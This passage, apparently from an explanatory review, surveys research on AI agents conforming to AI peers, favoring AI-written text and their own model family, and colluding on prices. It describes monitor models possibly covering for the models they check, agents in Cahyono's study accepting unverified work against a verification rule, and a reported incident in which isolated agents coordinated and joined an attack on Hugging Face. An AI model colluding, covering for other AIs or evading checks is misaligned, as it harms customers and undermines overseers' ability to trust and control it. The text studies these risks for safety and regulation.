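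The effect weakened further when the researchers asked models to explain their reasoning before answering. Conformity with unlabeled peers fell from 13.3 to 6.7 percent, and labeling the peers as AI or human no longer made a significant difference. The models were also fairly old and small (3 to 72 billion parameters), so the results may not apply to today's best systems. They are more relevant to cheap agents that companies run without reasoning.

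When one human gave the right answer and six AI peers gave a wrong one, the models followed the AI majority more often than when no human spoke up. Other kinds of outsiders had the same effect, and the increase was smallest for humans. Still, this is a bad sign for a human reviewer whose objection is one comment among many from AI reviewers. Soffer and colleagues recommend that each agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's.

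*Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias with two peers instead of seven. The researchers gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B human-like personas and showed them two different wrong answers, one from a peer with a similar persona and one from a peer with a dissimilar one. The models adopted the similar peer's error more often. Removing the persona descriptions eliminated most of the bias. Of three remedies that kept the descriptions, telling the models to judge arguments only on their logic worked best. Since all the personas represented people, the experiment can't show whether an AI trusts other AIs more than humans.

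### A preference for AI-written text

AI agents can disadvantage people even when they aren't told who is human. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a human and one by a language model. The prompt didn't say who wrote either description. The researchers also had human judges make the same choices, to check whether the AI descriptions were simply better.

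| Item described | AI judges choosing GPT-4's text | Human judges choosing GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The gap for products is too wide to dismiss easily, although there were only 13 human judges, and they were research assistants rather than customers. The other gaps are smaller, and there was essentially no gap for film descriptions written by the older GPT-3.5.

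However, the models prefer a way of writing, and humans can use it too. A shopkeeper who has an AI write the advertisements would have an advantage over one who writes them personally. Laurito and colleagues call the price of access to a good model a "gate tax" on people who want to avoid discrimination. They worry that the same preference could gradually push humans out of an economy run largely by autonomous agents.

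At least in this setting, the models don't seem to favor their own writing in particular. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed the same data to test whether each model liked its own text more than other models did. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, and the data would very probably have revealed a 5-point difference. Hiring may be different. Research described by the University of Maryland (2026) found that models screening job applicants may systematically prefer resumes written by the same model. An applicant could then lose out by writing a resume unaided or by using a different company's AI.

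Explicit authorship labels can reverse the preference. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports that Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale asked four models to judge statements on controversial topics and varied the supposed author. Most of the models agreed slightly less with a statement when told that another AI had written it. This is some evidence against a general preference for AIs. It also differs from Soffer and colleagues' result, perhaps because the questions in that study had correct answers, while these statements were matters of opinion.

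### Helping other AIs at a cost

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested newer models in more realistic work. In one of its seven settings, two agents share a queue for computing time. The first has just enough places to finish its jobs before a deadline, and the second can't run anything unless the first gives some up. Other settings measured whether an agent would comfort a colleague, offer practical help or protect the subjects of an experiment on AI models.

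The researchers also told agents which model they were dealing with. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated members of their own model family better than other models, while Grok 4.3 treated its own family worse. Averaged across the settings, the differences reached 13 percentage points. A later Claude model, Opus 5.5, was the one that barely copied favoritism in Chen's arbitrary groups, but a model that ignores group colors may still treat its own model family differently.

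This looks more like nepotism than anything in the point-sharing games did, but Cassel and colleagues don't know what causes it. The models may identify with their own model family, or they may expect a model that reasons as they do to be more trustworthy. All the recipients were AIs, so the study can't show whether agents would sacrifice a human's interests for another AI's. The researchers worry most about oversight, because people often use one model to monitor another, and a monitor that sympathizes with the model it is checking might cover for it. They say nobody has yet established that link in current models.

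*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated worked together, which hindered some of them in their own tasks. About 700 of them joined an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face. Cassel and colleagues caution that the agents may have come to see the whole group as a single self, in which case they may not have been acting out of concern for one another.

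## Do AI agents form cartels, and what holds them together?

A cartel works by direct reciprocity, since each seller keeps its price high as long as the others do, but the customers bear the cost. Suppose two sellers each earn 5 per period while both charge a high price. A seller that undercuts earns 9, but only once, because a price war follows and leaves both with 2 per period. If w is the chance of another period, holding the price is worth 5/(1 − w) on average, and undercutting is worth 9 + 2w/(1 − w). Holding the price pays if

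w ≥ (9 − 5)/(9 − 2) = 4/7,

or about 57 percent. Compared with the price war, the cartel raises the sellers' joint profit from 4 to 10 per period. Customers pay for all of this, and they typically lose more than the sellers gain, because some of them stop buying at the higher price.

### High prices without instructions to collude

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that even simple programs can learn to charge high prices without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how profitable each price seems in each situation and updates it by trial and error. In the simulated market, two sellers each offered a product that cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone, was about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both products would have charged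 about 1.92. The programs usually settled somewhat below the monopoly price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues took this as evidence that the programs punished price cuts. However, the learning took hundreds of thousands of periods, which would be slow and expensive in a real market.

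Large language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that LLM pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. According to Garra (2026), *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, which later repeated the experiment, two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in the same kind of market. They saw past prices, their own sales and profits, and notes they had written to themselves, but they could not talk to each other, and nobody told them to collude.

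Small changes in the prompt affected prices. Agents charged more when the prompt told them not to undermine profitability than when it reminded them that lower prices usually increase sales. Their notes often mentioned avoiding price wars. When Fish and colleagues restarted some runs from an earlier point and added concerns about price wars to the notes, prices rose. They also found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's last price, as it would if agents punished price cuts. Garra found that wording had the same effect on DeepSeek-V3.1, though prices were lower. With the profitability prompt, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29 percent with the other prompt.

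### Do agents punish price cuts?

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly whether agents punish a rival for cutting its price. An agent's writing about price wars doesn't prove punishment, because the agent may never start one. Prices that move together don't prove it either, because a seller that only wants the most profit this period will also follow a rival's cut part of the way. Tran and Yu copied a running market, including each agent's history and notes and the upcoming random numbers. In the copy, they forced one agent to cut its price for one period, and compared its rival's prices in the two versions.

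Suppose both agents charge 1.81 and one is forced to cut its price to 1.63 in the copy. If its rival then charges 1.63 in the copy but still 1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the full cut. A seller maximizing only its current profit would match about 30 to 45 percent of the cut. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment if it is clearly larger than that and the cut doesn't pay.

Of nine prompted LLMs that set prices, only GPT-5.2 punished rivals for cutting theirs. It matched a 10 percent cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. GPT-5.2 was probably also the most capable of the nine, so newer models may punish more often, although one model is weak evidence. Some of the other models also wrote about price wars or retaliation, but none retaliated.

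Many of these models seem to have charged high prices because they fixated on particular numbers. Multiplying all the amounts by ten, as if the currency had changed, should not affect how competitive a market is, but it did in six of seven tests. Tran and Yu also told one model to care only about the current period, which gives it no reason to punish its rival. Its prices still followed the rival's last price, the same pattern that Fish and colleagues had taken as a sign of punishment.

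Tran and Yu then trained small models by reinforcement learning, which made them more likely to repeat choices that earned more profit. Models trained against copies of themselves learned to add a fixed markup to their costs, and prices ended up near the competitive level. Models trained against a rival that played tit-for-tat learned not to undercut. Two agents trained this way both charged twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But neither responded when the other was forced to cut its price by 10 percent, so the cut was profitable.

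Training against a cheater produced agents that enforce high prices. The cheater undercut the monopoly price in about half of all periods, and only a costly price war would make it stop for a while. The agents tried such a war no more than 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities, too rarely to learn it, so they learned to match the cheater's cuts instead. When Tran and Yu paired such an agent with its own copy, both again charged twice their cost, but now each matched a 10 percent cut in full, and the cut lost money. This happened in four of nine training runs, though only narrowly in two of them. Even in these enforced cartels, cuts of up to 5 percent were profitable.

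These agents formed a cartel when one that had learned to copy price cuts competed against another that did the same, though nobody had trained them to run one. This could also happen when competing firms use the same model.

High prices alone don't prove that sellers have formed a cartel. The agents trained against tit-for-tat and those trained against a cheater both charged customers twice the cost and earned nearly the same profits, so an observer could not distinguish them using market data. How long the high prices last depends partly on whether sellers punish price cuts. A seller that tried a lower price would gain customers and profit if its rival didn't respond, but would lose money if its rival punished it.

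Economists disagree about whether Calvano and colleagues' programs punish price cuts. Tran and Yu's test suggests that Q-learners do, since the rival cut its price by 1.3 times as much as the deviator, and the deviation lost money. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners and saw the same response to a forced cut. But in 960 of those pairs, the rival also lowered its price after a forced price increase, which a cartel would have little reason to punish.

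Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable way to deviate over many periods, instead of testing only a one-period price cut. Deviating this way raised a program's profit by 17.5 percent on average. They conclude that prices stayed high because the programs had stopped trying alternatives, even though some were more profitable. Tran and Yu's enforced cartels also fail this stricter test, since small price cuts against them are profitable.

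### More sellers and different sellers

Most of these experiments pair two similar agents, but real markets often have more sellers, and the sellers differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both the number of agents and the differences between them. The agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and set prices for up to 1,000 periods, with ten runs for each set-up. The researchers prompted "patient" agents to value next period's profit at 95 percent of this period's, and impatient agents to ignore the future. They measured prices but did not test for punishment.

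| Patient sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Above the competitive price for that many sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers join. Under their demand formula, it is about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. The last column uses these prices. On this measure, five sellers still charged substantially more than the competitive price, even though their prices never settled and their figure of 1.51 is the average of the lowest final prices.

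The increase with three sellers is surprising because standard theory predicts that each additional seller makes collusion harder. The agents settled on 2.00, the price a single owner of all three products would charge. But 2.00 is also a round number and twice the cost, like the price that Tran and Yu's trained agents settled on, so the three sellers may not have coordinated any better than two did.

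Differences between sellers usually lowered prices. A patient and an impatient agent charged 10 percent more than the competitive price, compared with 22 percent for two patient ones. When one agent couldn't see its rival's past prices, the overcharge was 7 percent. The cartel example shows why hiding prices could make collusion harder. If a rival notices a price cut only half the time, holding the price pays only if the chance of another period is at least about 73 percent, compared with 57 percent if the rival always notices. Hiding prices also lowered GPT-5-mini's overcharge by 15 percentage points, but it started much higher and was still 42 percent.

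Pairing an LLM with a Q-learning program ended coordination. The LLM tried to hold a steady price, but the program's price kept changing, and the two never settled in 1,000 periods. Prices averaged 2 percent above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8 percent if it was still learning. Pairing the LLM with a smaller LLM, however, left prices 21 percent above the competitive level, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. Customers may therefore get little protection from competing sellers using LLMs of different sizes.

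The way a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as the model it chooses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market, in which products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most standard learning algorithms end up charging close to cost in this market. LLM agents that saw the full history of rival prices and chose a new price each period kept prices high. LLM agents that received only summaries and revised their plans every 25 periods moved toward the competitive price when they faced each other. Mixing set-ups didn't reliably make prices competitive, because one agent could keep its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both still charged more than cost.

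### After collusion has formed

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats collusion as a general risk from groups of AI systems, with markets as the standard example. It warns that AIs may learn to collude because it benefits them, even if their developers never intended it, and that colluding AIs could also get around safety checks.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied two agents that checked each other's work. Each examined a piece of code, then accepted or rejected the other's result. A rule allowed them to accept only after seeing the other's complete log, but the log never fit into the short messages they could send, so following the rule meant always rejecting. The rewards usually favored accepting. Cahyono counted a round as collusive if both agents broke the rule by accepting, to the detriment of whoever relied on the checks.

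Cahyono saved 15 histories for each of three models after the agents had started colluding, then continued each history under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents kept accepting.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
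| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent initially reduced collusion to zero because the newcomer always followed the rule. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept unverified work too. When the newcomer was a different model, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

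"Collusion" may be too strong a word for how this began, since accepting a summary is a reasonable response to a rule that nobody can follow. Cahyono agrees, and thinks the problem is what happened after the reward stopped. Once complete logs fit into the messages, agents that had colluded before accepted only 2 of 135 deliberately faulty pieces of work. They had apparently adopted a workaround and were still able and willing to check.

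These results conflict less than they seem to with the fragility that Keppo and colleagues found, because the two studies mostly measure different things. Keppo and colleagues mixed different sellers from the start, while Cahyono changed the conditions after a habit had formed. A seller also can't easily keep its price high alone, because a rival that undercuts it takes its customers, whereas an agent can keep accepting summaries whatever its partner does. Both studies found that using different LLMs offers little protection.

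Neither study replaced an LLM seller in a market where prices were already high. Cahyono tried two market settings, but new agents had no competitive default to return to, so the trials could not show whether collusion persisted. Replacing Q-learners reduces collusion, at least temporarily. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had trained separately and no longer learned, the average price fell from 67 percent to 13 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues' programs partly recovered their high profits after a similar swap because they could keep learning.

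### Written rules and enforced rules

Garra tested three remedies on the DeepSeek agents with the profitability prompt, using seven runs for each. Without a remedy, prices ended up 57 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 24 percent. Expected damages, which cut a seller's profit in proportion to its accumulated overcharging, reduced it to 8 percent, although the agents saw only their lower profits, not the rule behind them. Adding a third seller that picked random prices around the old competitive price had the largest effect and pushed prices below the competitive level for three sellers, but a regulator could hardly add such a seller to a real market.

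*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared written and enforced rules against collusion in a Cournot market, where firms choose quantities instead of prices. Two firms made two products, so they could collude by each taking over one of them. There were 90 runs under each set of rules. With no rules, half of the runs ended in severe collusion, and a written ban in the prompt brought no reliable improvement. In the enforced version, a program watched the public market data and responded to signs of collusion with warnings, then fines, then suspension. Firms could regain good standing by changing their behavior. With enforcement, 5.6 percent of runs ended in severe collusion.

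Enforcement reduced collusion but didn't eliminate it. The average score fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale where 2 means moderate and 4 means severe. The agents also received a notice about their status every round, so the fines may not have caused the whole drop.

Under Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' condition for deterrence, the expected sanction has to at least match the gain from colluding, much like the condition for fines under institutions. In the cartel example, each seller gains 3 per period compared with the price war. If the chance of a sanction is one in four, the sanction has to cost at least 12.

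Written rules can work on some models. When Keppo and colleagues instructed two patient GPT-5-mini agents in their prompts to avoid collusion, prices fell from 57 percent above the competitive level to 29 percent below it, close to cost. But a seller whose profit nearly disappears has a strong reason to delete the instruction, and regulators would struggle to check that it stayed in the prompt. Enforced rules don't depend on the seller's cooperation in this way.

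### Collusion without an agreement

Competition law may miss much of this because, as Calvano and colleagues point out, it usually targets explicit agreements between competitors. If two firms each tell an agent to maximize profit and the agents separately learn to keep prices high, investigators may find no agreement. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for their own results because of its legal meaning.

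Agents that can talk may leave clearer evidence of collusion. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes a simulated auction in which models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to set price floors, although nobody had told them to collude. One seller proposed a common price for the next round and told another that nobody should undercut it.

Authorities can also target the conditions that make coordination easier. The US Justice Department's settlement with the pricing software company RealPage focused on the use of competitors' nonpublic data. Keppo and colleagues found lower prices when one agent could not see its rival's past prices, which they take as support for this approach.

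Tran and Yu's method suggests another option, which is to run copies of firms' agents in a simulated market, force one to cut its price and see whether its rival punishes it. That could provide evidence of an enforced cartel even when the agents never communicated. But the test would not detect agents that keep prices high without punishing anyone, even if their customers paid just as much.
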